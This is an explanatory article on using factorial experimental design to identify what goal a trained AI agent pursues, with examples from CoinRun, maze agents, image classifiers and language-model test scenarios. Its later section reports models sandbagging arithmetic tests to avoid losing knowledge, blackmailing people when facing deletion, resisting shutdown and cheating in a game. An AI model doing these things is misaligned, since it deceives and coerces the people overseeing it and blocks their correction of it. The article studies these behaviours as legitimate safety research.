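# Factorial design of test environments for identifying an agent's goal

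## Why the same behaviour can fit many goals

Factorial design is a method of planning experiments in which the experimenter varies several things at once, in chosen combinations, and then works out how much each contributed to the result. The statistician Ronald Fisher argued for it in the 1920s for use in agricultural field trials. It can also help identify the goal of an AI agent, a program that observes a situation and chooses actions in it. An agent may do its task very well and still leave its makers unsure what goal it is pursuing, because several properties of the training environment, called *features*, always occurred together and the agent could be guided by any of them. A *candidate goal* is any hypothesis about what the agent is pursuing that fits its behaviour in training. To separate the candidates, researchers have to build new environments in which the features no longer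 always occur together, and they can use the theory of factorial experiments to decide which ones to build.

### CoinRun

The standard example comes from a simple video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, in which a character starts at the far left of an obstacle course and has to reach a single coin at the far right. An attempt ends when the character hits an obstacle, collects the coin or uses up 1,000 time steps. Only the coin brings any reward. A program generates the courses, so the supply is practically unlimited. (Players would call a course a level, but that word has another meaning in the theory of experiments.)

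Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 of these courses for 200 million time steps. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and an algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. They then tested the agent on new courses with the coin at a random, reachable place. The agent got past the obstacles as well as before but mostly ignored the coin. Sometimes it ran into the coin by accident, and often it missed the coin and carried on to the end of the course.

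Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment on 50,000 courses with a randomly placed coin. Their agent got the coin 59.13% of the time, but a script that only moves right and sometimes jumps got it 55.50% of the time, because a coin between start and finish is hard to miss. The agent's success rate is therefore weak evidence that it was pursuing coins. Armstrong and colleagues think the remaining 3.63 points plausibly reflect the agent's skill at staying alive, and they show one episode in which it jumps up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, ran what is probably the cleaner check, in which making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's average reward over 1,000 episodes.

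The failure quickly becomes less common once training includes some courses that break the pattern. Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin at a random place in 1, 2, 5 or 10% of courses, and agents ran past the coin to the end less often as that percentage rose. A later team interpreted the experiment as showing that 2% was enough to prevent the failure. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, the coin was always somewhere in the last fifth of the course during training, yet the resulting agent went for coins anywhere.

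### Why more of the same training does not help

Suppose one reward function rewards touching the coin and another rewards reaching the right-hand end. On every original training course, both give their reward at the same moment. An agent that pursues either one therefore collects the same reward, and the training algorithm, which works from the reward, cannot distinguish between them. More courses of the same kind would not change this. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and includes a lemma stating that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce an agent with the wrong one. Anyone who tries to infer a reward function from observed behaviour faces the same problem.

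In practice, which goal an agent learns depends on its inductive bias, the tendency to find some solutions more easily than others. Koch and colleagues guess that their agent learned "go right" because it is such a simple rule for action. The agent may not even have detected the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a second program to decide when a CoinRun agent should hand control to an expert. When this program worked from the raw picture, it called the expert 11.4% of the time with a coin present and never without one. When it worked from the agent's internal state, it called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin and 13.4% without one, and its calls clustered near ledges. Their explanation is that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

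Moving the coin ruled it out as the agent's goal but left at least two other candidates, the wall at the end and rightward movement itself. Koch and colleagues tested the wall by making it permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. An environment suite, the whole set of test environments, can separate only those candidate goals whose features its builders thought to vary independently.

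### The wrong goal and the broken agent

Not every failure in a new environment reveals a goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, compares the coin result with a CoinRun agent that can no longer play because changing the image's contrast corrupted what it sees. The agent that runs past the coin can still play well, and this second kind of failure, competent pursuit of an unintended goal, is called *goal misgeneralization*.

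Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in a single agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck in one place. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that partner fluently through the obstacles, even though it could observe the negative reward it was accumulating. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent's behaviour fits some other goal and the agent is still capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would get it to do the task.

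Koch and colleagues generated paths in a small grid world and estimated the probability that each came from a goal-directed agent. They compared how well two kinds of model explained each path, one that assumes a destination and one that only maps what lies ahead to an action. The probability was 0.9999 for paths that led reliably to the place where the goal used to be, and 0.0674 for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route. The method needs a prior over possible goals and, as they acknowledge, becomes intractable in large environments.

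If an experimenter counts only how often the agent reaches the coin, an agent that fell into a pit looks the same as one that preferred the wall. Tests should therefore record dying or getting stuck as a third outcome. Koch and colleagues counted these episodes separately from those in which the agent missed the coin and finished the course. There is some reason to expect behaviour in the finished episodes to be regular enough to study, since Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, could predict which of two objects a maze agent would favour in about 90% of held-out pairs.

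### How rare the telling environments can be

CoinRun doesn't show how much of the training has to break the pattern. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this question using a true goal and a proxy goal. In a *non-distinguishing* environment, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. In a *distinguishing* environment, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short on the true goal by more than a fixed amount C. Let α be the share of distinguishing environments in training and β their larger share in deployment.

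Standard training maximises average reward over a fixed mix of environments, but in practice it stops short of the maximum by some amount ε. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing in the non-distinguishing environments and at most 1 in each distinguishing one. If distinguishing environments make up a share α of the mix, the policy's average loss is therefore at most α. When α is no bigger than ε, the policy counts as good enough, and training may settle on it. This is the core of the paper's first theorem, which adds that the policy can fall short in deployment by more than β times C. The theorem shows that this failure is possible, but how likely it is depends again on inductive bias.

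The alternative is *minimax regret* training. Regret is the gap between the reward the agent gets in an environment and the best reward possible there. An adversary picks the environments with the largest regret, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the cheese whenever it is away from its usual corner, its regret is large in just those mazes, so the adversary keeps choosing them. By the second theorem, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible is also within ε of the best on the true goal, whatever mix of the available environments it meets in deployment.

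Their experiments mostly support this. In mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner, agents with standard training went to the corner unless about 10% of mazes had the cheese elsewhere. When the proxy was a dish that normally held the cheese, separating the two in 1% of mazes was enough for standard training to generalise correctly. All the regret-based methods generalised correctly in the corner mazes at 1%. The strongest did so in every task at every nonzero share tested, down to one maze in 100,000, but it had access to each maze's true best score. In a third task, with keys and chests, one method that had to estimate the best score did worse than standard training.

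The 10% figure is sobering compared with CoinRun's 2% because it means that an agent may not learn from a few counterexamples in its training data, so testing is still necessary. Testing is easier than training in one respect, since a tester needs no reward signal in the distinguishing environments and only has to build them and watch the agent. It is harder in another respect, since a tester has to list the candidate goals first, whereas the adversary can find distinguishing environments without anyone having named the proxy.

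### Two features, four environments

The vocabulary of factorial experiments is easiest to learn on the smallest case. Imagine an agent in a maze with a marked spot and a plain exit. The experimenter varies two features of the spot, whether it holds a coin and whether the right-hand wall is near or far. A feature that the experimenter varies is a *factor*, and its settings are its *levels*, coded +1 for present (or near) and −1 for absent (or far). One combination of levels, and so one environment, is a *run*. The agent may make many attempts in it, and each attempt is an *episode*. The *response* is the behaviour the experimenter measures, here the share of episodes in which the agent goes to the spot rather than to the exit. With invented figures:

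| Run | A: coin | B: right-hand wall | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 (absent) | −1 (far) | 0.10 |
| 2 | +1 (present) | −1 (far) | 0.20 |
| 3 | −1 (absent) | +1 (near) | 0.60 |
| 4 | +1 (present) | +1 (near) | 0.90 |

The *main effect* of a factor is the average response at its +1 level minus the average at its −1 level. The coin's main effect is (0.20 + 0.90)/2 − (0.10 + 0.60)/2 = 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.20. The wall's is (0.60 + 0.90)/2 − (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60, three times as large. Both calculations use all four runs.

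The coin does not matter equally everywhere, though. With the wall far it raises the response by 0.10, and with the wall near by 0.30. This dependence of one factor's effect on the level of another is an *interaction*. By convention its size is half the difference, (0.30 − 0.10)/2 = 0.10. The halving lets the same recipe serve for all three effects: multiply the codes of A and B in each row, then subtract the average response where the product is −1 from the average where it is +1. That gives (0.10 + 0.90)/2 − (0.20 + 0.60)/2 = 0.10 again. The overall mean, 0.45, and the three effects together reproduce the four responses exactly:

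response = 0.45 + 0.10·A + 0.30·B + 0.05·A·B

Each coefficient is half the corresponding effect, because going from −1 to +1 is a step of two.

In these terms, CoinRun's training consisted only of run 4. The 100,000 courses had different pits and monsters, but all of them had the coin and the wall. More episodes would give a more precise estimate of the 0.90 but leave the other three cells empty, and no effect can be computed without those cells.

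Koch and colleagues made nearly this measurement on a real agent. Besides the part that chooses actions, their agent has a "critic", which estimates future reward. They showed the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun courses, with and without a coin in view. Its estimate was much higher at the end of a course than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. In factorial terms, this is a large main effect of position, a main effect of the coin close to zero, and no visible interaction. The inferred goal also depends heavily on which response is measured. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so by that measure the goal was the wall, but the agent's actions carried it straight through.

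### A maze with five features

Real environments tie together more than two features. Suppose engineers trained a maze agent to reach a spot that always had the same five:

| Factor | Level +1, as in training | Level −1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | the spot holds a coin | no coin |
| B | it is at the right-hand wall | it is away from that wall |
| C | it is yellow | it is grey |
| D | it is beside a lamp | no lamp nearby |
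| E | it is behind an open door | no door on the way |

As before, the response is the share of episodes in which the agent goes to the spot rather than to a plain exit, which has none of the five features. Episodes that end at neither place are counted separately. After training, the agent reaches the spot nearly every time. This behaviour fits a goal of reaching coins, the right-hand wall, anything yellow, lamps or open doors. It also fits many mixtures of these goals, such as wanting coins only where there is light.

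A *full factorial* includes every combination of levels. With two levels for each of k features, it has 2^k environments, so five features need 32. The agent was trained in one of these 32, with every factor at +1.

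## Turning candidate goals into factors

In the maze example, the five factors were already chosen. A real investigation starts with a list of guesses about the agent's goal, and the experimenter has to turn each guess into a factor to vary. No later analysis can correct mistakes made at this stage.

### From a guess to a factor

To test the guess that the maze agent is pursuing coins, the experimenter first has to spell out what such an agent would do in mazes it has never seen. It should go to the spot whenever the spot holds a coin, whatever the spot's colour or position, and otherwise show no preference between the spot and the exit. Two guesses that imply the same behaviour in every environment anyone can build count as one candidate. In CoinRun, "go right" and "reach the wall" were effectively one candidate until Koch and colleagues made the wall permeable.

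The next step is to find the feature on which the prediction depends, here the coin, and to give it two levels. The +1 level is normally the setting from training, because the agent is known to respond there. The −1 level should remove the feature and leave everything else alone, including how well the agent can see the spot. This is harder than it sounds, and it helps to write down what else might change:

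| Candidate goal | The agent goes to the spot when | Factor | What may change along with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| coins | it holds a coin | A | a gold coin takes some yellow away with it |
| the right-hand wall | it is at that wall | B | the walk from the start gets longer or shorter |
| yellow things | it is yellow | C | a grey spot may be harder to see |
| lamps | it is beside a lamp | D | without the lamp, the coin may be in the dark |
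| open doors | it is behind an open door | E | without the door, the route looks different |

Most of these problems can be fixed. The experimenter can leave a yellow patch when removing a gold coin, or move the starting point to keep the walk the same length. A few combinations may be impossible to build.

Sometimes the side effects can be measured. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) tested several filters on 800 images to find a way to remove texture from photographs without harming shape. A box blur cut the texture score to 19% of its original value but cut the shape score to 36%. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces and preserves edges, kept 80% of the shape score but 52% of the texture score. None of the filters removed only texture, so they had to accept a compromise.

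The last step is to choose the response, which must be something we can predict from every candidate goal. The number of coins collected would be a poor choice, since an agent that wants lamps might collect many or few. The share of episodes in which the agent goes to the spot works for all five goals, because each goal implies a high share in some environments and a lower one in others.

### Two ways to lay out the choice

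The maze, with its plain exit as the alternative, uses *present-or-absent coding*, which measures how much each feature adds to the attraction of the spot. This coding is weak when all five features are absent, because the spot then offers no more than the exit does. An agent with any of the five goals has no reason to go to either, and may wander or fall back on a habit. A response of 0.5 there means something quite different from a 0.5 that comes from two attractive options. The coding also has a ceiling. If a coin alone brings the agent to the spot in 98% of episodes, adding a lamp can't raise that rate much.

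*Conflict coding* replaces the exit with a second target and places each feature on one target or the other. The code +1 now means "on the first target" and −1 means "on the second", and the response is the share of episodes in which the agent goes to the first. Every feature is present in every environment, so an agent with any of the listed goals always has a reason to act. (Reversing all the codes merely swaps the two targets, a symmetry that matters for the analysis of interactions.) Conflict coding measures which feature wins. Three invented agents show why neither coding is enough by itself:

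| Choice and response | Wants only coins | Wants coins, settles for yellow | Wants either equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin or plain exit: share going to the coin | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Yellow spot or plain exit: share going to yellow | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Coin or yellow spot: share going to the coin | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The conflict in the bottom row doesn't distinguish the agent that wants only coins from the one that prefers coins but would settle for yellow. The plain alternatives don't distinguish the second agent from one that wants coins and yellow equally.

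Researchers who study image classifiers disagree about this same choice. Their standard conflict test uses 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one kind of object with the texture of another. Convolutional networks, a common type of classifier, tended to classify these by texture, and many people concluded that such networks rely on texture. Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one feature at a time in ordinary photographs. A standard convolutional network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture, but only 28% when they cut the picture into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. They argue that a feature can win a conflict by being more salient, even if the network relies on something else in normal use. In the standard test, the texture covers the background as well as the object, which gives it an unfair advantage. Their own comparison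 is also somewhat unfair, because by their measures the smoothing left about half the texture while the shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to how the standard test is scored. The score is the number of correct shape answers divided by the total number of correct shape and texture answers. A network that gets the shape right in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% scores 0.8, and so does a network with 80% and 20%, although the first hardly responds to either feature. In practice, convolutional networks that could give any answer they had learned named the shape in 4% of the standard conflict pictures and the texture in 21%, so about three quarters of their answers were neither. The pictures are part of the cause. In one, an elephant's texture makes the shape of a keyboard unrecognisable.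 For an agent with two targets, the experimenter should therefore report how often it reaches each one and how often it reaches neither, and should check beforehand that both rival features are easy to detect.

The two codings can also give noticeably different pictures of the same system. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid one of ten textures over photographs of ten kinds of object, and varied how often the texture matched the object in training. They fitted simple classifiers on seven fixed ways of representing the images and averaged the results:

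| Texture matches object in training | Right on matched pictures | Right on conflicting pictures | Texture's class chosen in conflict | Right with the texture removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% | 65.9% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 62.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 35.6% |

The classifiers in the bottom row appear perfect on pictures like those they trained on but do very badly in the conflict test, where guessing would give 10%. With the texture removed, however, they named the object correctly in over a third of pictures. They had therefore learned something about the objects, which the conflict test alone would not have shown.

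### Control environments

Suppose the experimenter moves the spot away from the right-hand wall and the response falls to 0.1. Either an agent that wants the wall or one that cannot find its way to the new place would behave this way. To tell them apart, the experimenter can narrow the maze so that the same walk ends at the right-hand wall. An agent that now arrives reliably was capable of the walk all along. If the experimenter cannot build such an environment, a little extra training on the new route can serve the same purpose, in line with Shah and colleagues' test of capability.

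A study of maze agents shows how much work good controls take. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem, which suggested that it had learned the target's colour rather than its shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined this result with over 1,000 agents and over 10 million test episodes. They noticed that the agent receives a shrunken version of the picture, in which lines vanished about 50% of the time and gems only about 20%, so the gem had an advantage unrelated to colour.

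Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore redrew the objects in pure colours that stayed visible, and used small 5-by-5 mazes without dead ends, so that neither object could block the way to the other. To measure how often an agent steps on an object by accident, they paired the yellow line with an invisible object, which the agent stepped on in about 20% of its trips. A share of about 80% is therefore the strongest preference that can be measured in this maze. The script that only moved right and jumped provided the same kind of correction in CoinRun. Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked capability by episode length, which averaged 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random.

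### Colour or shape?

With these controls in place, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which determined each network's starting weights and training mazes. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original result, though several had no preference and were just as capable. When the researchers made the line green, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

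Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that some agents' apparent pursuit of a shape came from how they detected color. An agent receives the picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through either the red grid or the green one, and training gives it no reason to favor either. They suggest that agents using the green grid preferred the green line and agents using the red grid preferred the yellow gem.

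To test this, they trained 100 further agents on plain black backgrounds. Given a red line and a green line, these agents split about evenly. An agent's choice between the lines predicted its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, accounting for 56% of the variation between agents. This is decent support, but much of the variation remains unexplained. A yellow gem also appears in the green grid, so the choice of grid alone wouldn't make an agent prefer a green line to a yellow gem, and shape may still play some part.

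The levels "yellow" and "not yellow" mistakenly combined two features that the agents could learn from. A red line removes one of these features, and a green line removes the other. An experimenter who used only red at the −1 level would have reported that the agents pursued colour, and one who used only green would have reported a mixture of colour and shape. When a feature might have parts, it is worth testing more than one way of removing it.

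The random seed can also affect which goal an agent learns. In a larger run, 512 agents learned to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still fully capable. A test suite therefore identifies the goal of one trained agent, and retraining with the same recipe may produce an agent with a different goal.

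### Features missing from the list

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built a more general version of this test for image classifiers. They first trained a network on *diagonal* data, in which the features always change together. With three colours, three shapes and three sizes, for example, the first label always comes with the first colour, shape and size, so any one feature is enough to get every answer right. They then tested the network on all combinations, including the *off-diagonal* ones, in which the features correspond to different labels.

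For each feature they compute an *unbiased accuracy*, which is the share of all combinations for which the network gives that feature's label. If every feature has L settings, a network that follows only colour scores 1 for colour and 1/L for each other feature, because a shape chosen independently has the same label as the colour in one of every L combinations. On drawn shapes with L = 3, colour scored close to 1 in all three types of network they tried. In two of the types the other features stayed at about 33.3%, which matches 1/L.

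The ranking of features hardly changed over 10 random starts, unlike the maze agents' preferences. This is probably because red and green are about equally easy to learn, whereas colour is much easier than shape. Scimeca and colleagues estimate that a network needs about 1,200 parameters to memorise the colour labels and 17,600 to memorise the shape labels. When they left colour out of the diagonal set, the networks favoured size instead, so a feature with no effect in one suite may still be the agent's second choice.

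In photographs of faces, age, gender and ethnicity had two settings each. The networks were right on 100% of the diagonal faces, but none of the three features had an unbiased accuracy high enough to account for this. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks were using another, unlabelled feature. This is plausible, but a blend of the three listed features could produce much the same result. For example, a network that took a majority vote among them would be right on every diagonal face and would score 0.75 for each feature, since the other two features outvote it in a quarter of the combinations. One could test between these explanations by comparing faces with the same age, gender and ethnicity settings. A majority vote gives all of them the same answer, so systematic differences in the network's answers would point to an unlisted feature.

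The same thing can easily happen in the maze. Suppose the coin glints and the agent is pursuing the glint. The glint appears in every environment with a coin and in no others, so the experimenter will attribute the whole effect to the coin. Running more episodes or choosing better among the 32 combinations cannot correct this, because the glint never varies separately from factor A.

Three methods partly guard against the influence of unlisted features. Scimeca and colleagues randomly vary the features outside their chosen set, which stops those features from lining up with the listed ones. The experimenter can also build a feature in two ways, such as a shiny coin and a dull one, and see whether the effect survives. Finally, the environment with all five features absent gives the agent no listed reason to act, so if it still goes to the bare spot more often than a control for accidental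 visits would predict, something unlisted is attracting it. This test misses anything that disappears along with a listed feature, as the glint does. Conflict coding has no such environment, because every feature is always on one of the targets.

### Scenarios made of text

When the agent is a language model, its environment consists largely of text, such as instructions, files and messages. The features are then sentences or passages, and it is hard to change one without changing how the model reads the rest. Gerson Kroiz, Aditya Singh and colleagues built more than 20 such environments to practise working out why a model did something, and in March 2026 they published five principles for designing them:

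- The behaviour should have several plausible causes, or no obvious one.
- It should not follow from a well-known tendency, such as trained honesty.
- The instructions should have a single clear reading.
- Nothing in the scenario should nudge the model towards the behaviour.
- The scenario should be realistic, and the model should not treat it as a test.

Each principle comes with a check. The check for clear instructions is to clarify the priorities and see whether the behaviour disappears. It did in an environment by Palisade Research, where models resisted shutdown until the instructions put it ahead of finishing the task. The check for nudges is whether the scenario supplies both a bad action and a reason for it. One of the group's own environments failed this check because it contained a note, supposedly from an earlier copy of the model, that told the model to leave a file out of its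 report and explained that this would avoid retraining.

The principles can be hard to satisfy together. Some models cheated in a number-guessing game, which was suitably surprising, but the game was unrealistic because its source code revealed where the answer was. A task about a funding email was realistic, but the models' whistleblowing in it was roughly what one would expect from their training. The principles on instructions and nudges both call for removing a rival explanation. In a factorial suite, the designer can instead keep the rival explanation and make it a factor.

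Their main worked example concerns *sandbagging*, deliberately doing badly on a test. The model DeepSeek R1 received some arithmetic questions, with a request that began by explaining that the testers wanted to find out whether it could be deployed or needed more training. It then read in a documentation file that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would have its knowledge of arithmetic removed. R1 can score close to 100%, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of attempts. One candidate goal is to avoid losing its knowledge. Another is to do what the user wants, since R1 could have taken the two passages together as a request for a low score. Kroiz and colleagues rewrote the scenario in two ways to make the user's wishes clearer:

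| Version | Sentence about deployment in the request | Documentation | Passage on the consequences | Scores of 50% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | present | short | in plain view | about 60% |
| Rewrite 1 | removed | longer | under a comment telling models to ignore it | 6.5% |
| Rewrite 2 | removed | longer | in a changelog, as text removed from models' view but still in force | 4.2% |

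Both rates are close to the control rate for honest mistakes, which is how often R1 scores that badly when it has an incentive to do well. Kroiz and colleagues conclude that the sandbagging came entirely from confusion about what the user wanted. In its written reasoning, R1 often quoted the sentence about deployment and inferred that it was supposed to underperform, which supports their conclusion.

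The rates alone establish less, because each rewrite made three changes at once, two of which were the same in both. The drop of more than 50 points reflects all three changes together, and the table doesn't show how much came from the missing sentence, the longer file or the treatment of the passage on consequences. The rewrites could also reduce sandbagging under either candidate goal. A comment telling models to ignore the threat makes the user's wishes clearer but also makes the threat less prominent, so a model whose goal was to keep its knowledge might stop sandbagging too. Rewrite 2 is better evidence here because its note stated that the policy still applied, though a threat is easier to overlook in a changelog.

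A change to a single passage is easier to interpret. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a later post on the same kind of investigation, describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people when it faced deletion. Removing one instruction, which told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, reduced the blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. The instruction clearly mattered in that scenario, but the result doesn't settle which goal the model was pursuing when it followed the instruction.

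For R1, the length of the file and the sentence about deployment have two settings each, and the passage on consequences has three, which makes twelve combinations. Kroiz and colleagues report three of them. Putting the deployment sentence back into rewrite 2, with nothing else changed, would show whether it can restore the sandbagging. To test the goal of avoiding knowledge loss, the experimenter needs to add the threat itself as a factor. Its −1 level could be a passage of the same length, in the same place, in which a high score has no consequence for the model.

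## Measuring effects: one change at a time or all together

In the blackmail experiment with Claude Opus 4.1, the researchers removed only one instruction from the scenario. Machine learning researchers call this an *ablation*, and it is the usual way to find out what an AI system responds to. For the maze agent, an ablation would use the training environment, which has all five features, and five more environments, each with one feature removed. The alternative is a *balanced* design, such as the full factorial with its 32 environments, which varies all the features together so that each is present in half of the environments.

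### Two ways to spend the same episodes

Suppose the experimenter can run N episodes in total. Let s² be the variance of a single episode, and assume for now that it is the same in every environment. The average of n episodes then has variance s²/n.

With k features, the ablation has k + 1 environments, and each gets N/(k+1) episodes. The coin's effect is the difference between two of these averages, and their variances add up:

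variance, one change at a time = s²(k+1)/N + s²(k+1)/N = 2(k+1)s²/N

In the balanced design, the coin is present in N/2 episodes and absent in the other N/2, so

variance, balanced = 2s²/N + 2s²/N = 4s²/N

The ratio of the two is (k+1)/2, which is 3 for five features. The balanced design does better because every episode helps estimate all five effects. In the ablation, an episode without the lamp doesn't help estimate the coin's effect.

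*Use Factorial Design To Improve Experimental Reproducibility* (Gunter, 2018) shows the same thing with eight flasks of cultured cells. A laboratory that changes one thing at a time gets two comparisons between two batches of a reagent. Arranging the same eight flasks as a factorial gives four comparisons, over a wider range of temperatures.

For yes-or-no behaviour with probability p, the variance of an episode is p(1−p), which is 0.25 when p is 50%. The standard error is the square root of the variance of the estimate. A standard error of 0.05, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.10, takes this many episodes in the maze:

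| Design | Environments | Variance of an effect | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 32 | 4s²/N | 400 |
| One at a time, equal shares | 6 | 12s²/N | 1,200 |
| One at a time, more episodes at the baseline | 6 | about 10.5s²/N | about 1,050 |

The last row shows the fairest version of the ablation. All five comparisons use the baseline, so the estimates are slightly more precise when the baseline gets √5 times as many episodes as each of the other environments. In all three designs, halving the standard error takes four times as many episodes.

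CADIO's *You claim that factorial experiments make highly economical use of experimental participants* explains that a trial of health interventions can have very few participants in each combination of factors, as long as each level of each factor has enough in total. Similarly, the balanced design has only 12 or 13 of the 400 episodes in each environment, but 200 episodes with the coin and 200 without it.

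The savings grow with the number of features. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes a trial of seven components of a depression treatment. The trial needed 632 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect of any one component. By the formulas above, changing one component at a time would take about 2,500 people for the same precision, and seven separate experiments, each with its own control group, would take about 4,400.

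The balanced design also estimates every interaction in the maze, each with the same variance of 4s²/N. The ablation can't estimate any, because it never removes two features together.

A design can have this precision without using all 32 environments, provided that for every pair of features, each of the four combinations of levels appears equally often. The main effects of the other features then cancel out of each comparison. Statisticians call such a design an orthogonal array of strength two, and *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) notes that it can be much smaller than the full factorial. However, the smaller design introduces aliasing, which means that some effects can no longer be separated from each other.

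### An effect at one baseline or an average over many

So far the comparison has treated both designs as measuring the same thing, which is true only if the features don't interact. Take the agent from the earlier example that wants coins and yellow things equally. Suppose it goes to the spot in 95% of episodes if the spot has a coin, is yellow or both, and in 50% if it has neither. Its response to the coin then depends on where the experimenter starts:

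| Comparison | Effect of the coin |
|---|---|
| Remove the coin from a yellow spot | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 |
| Add the coin to a grey spot | 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 |
| Average of the two, the main effect | 0.225 |

An ablation from the training environment would show no effect of either the coin or yellow, so the experimenter might conclude that the agent cares about neither, although it cares about both. Zhou and Gilmour (2024) derive the general relation between effects at a baseline and averaged effects in *Q_B-Optimal Two-Level Designs for the Baseline Parameterization*. With two features, the coin's effect is its main effect plus the interaction on a yellow spot, and its main effect minus the interaction on a grey spot. Here the main effect is 0.225 and the interaction is −0.225, which gives the 0 and the 0.45 in the table.

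The main effect has its own weakness, since it is an average that depends on the mix of environments in the suite. The lecture notes *Multi-Factor Experiments* say that such an average may be fine if the settings occur in the experiment in the same proportions as in the population of interest. A factorial suite gives every combination equal weight. In the earlier two-feature example, the coin's effect was 0.30 with the wall near and 0.10 with it far, so its main effect was 0.20. If 90% of the mazes the agent will meet have the wall near, the relevant average is 0.28.

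Sometimes the experimenter wants to know the effect at one baseline. Miller and Tang give the example of a practitioner who wants to change only one or two things in an established process. Similarly, a developer whose agent will work in a fixed setting, and who wants to know what happens if the lamps go out, should remove the lamps from that setting. Averaging over mazes with and without coins would give the lamps' average effect across those mazes, which may differ from their effect in the agent's setting.

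Changing one factor at a time can also take less work when episodes vary little. If the agent always does the same thing in the same environment, the ablation needs only one episode in each of its six environments, and most of the work in the full factorial is building its 32 environments. The statistician Cuthbert Daniel argued that one-at-a-time experiments are efficient when random error is small compared with the expected effects, but may give biased estimates. Interactions between two factors can usually explain the bias.

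*System Design for Digital Experimentation and Explanation Generation* (Tosch, 2020) describes a tool that looks for the causes of an agent's behaviour in Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against rows of bricks. Tosch accepts that factorial experiments are more efficient, but the tool changes one variable at a time for practical reasons. The game has over 1,500 variables, too many even for a fractional factorial design. Some variables overlap, such as the paddle's position and its distance from the ball, so an experimenter can't set them independently. The game may also overwrite a setting one time step later. A suite built around five candidate goals avoids the problem of too many variables, but the other two problems can easily arise. An experimenter should therefore check that every combination of levels is still in place when the agent makes its choice.

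### More episodes or more environments

A single comparison can mislead when the agent behaves partly at random. One of Tosch's test agents was a script that follows the ball but sometimes makes a random move. In 16 of 30 searches for what made it move in the opposite direction to the ball, the result was a property of a brick, such as its colour or width. The script uses none of these properties, and the agent had moved differently after the change only by chance.

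One result that did recur was that the agent aimed left instead of right when the tool shifted the paddle. Tosch replayed four of these cases with 100 random seeds each. The agent never aimed left before the shift. After it, the agent aimed left in 6% of replays in one case and in 56%, 60% and 91% in the others. The size of the shift doesn't explain the differences, since the largest shift produced the 60%, not the 91%. More replays of the first case alone would have made the 6% estimate more precise, but they wouldn't have shown how much the effect varies between cases.

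These cases show two sources of variation. Episodes in the same environment differ because the agent or the environment behaves partly at random. Environments also differ in ways that the listed features don't capture, such as the layout of the walls or the starting position. A newly built environment with the same levels is called a *replicate*, while another episode in the same environment is a *repeat*.

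Let τ² be the variance between environments with the same levels, and let s² now be the variance between episodes within one environment. If the suite has m environments that vary independently, with N episodes divided equally among them, then

variance of a main effect = 4τ²/m + 4s²/N

Running more episodes shrinks only the second term. Suppose the response is around 50% and environments with the same levels typically differ from their average by 10 points, so τ² is 0.01. The two variances must add up to 0.25, so s² is 0.24.

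| Layouts of each combination | Environments | Episodes in each | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 25 | 800 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 32 | 250 | 8,000 | 0.037 |
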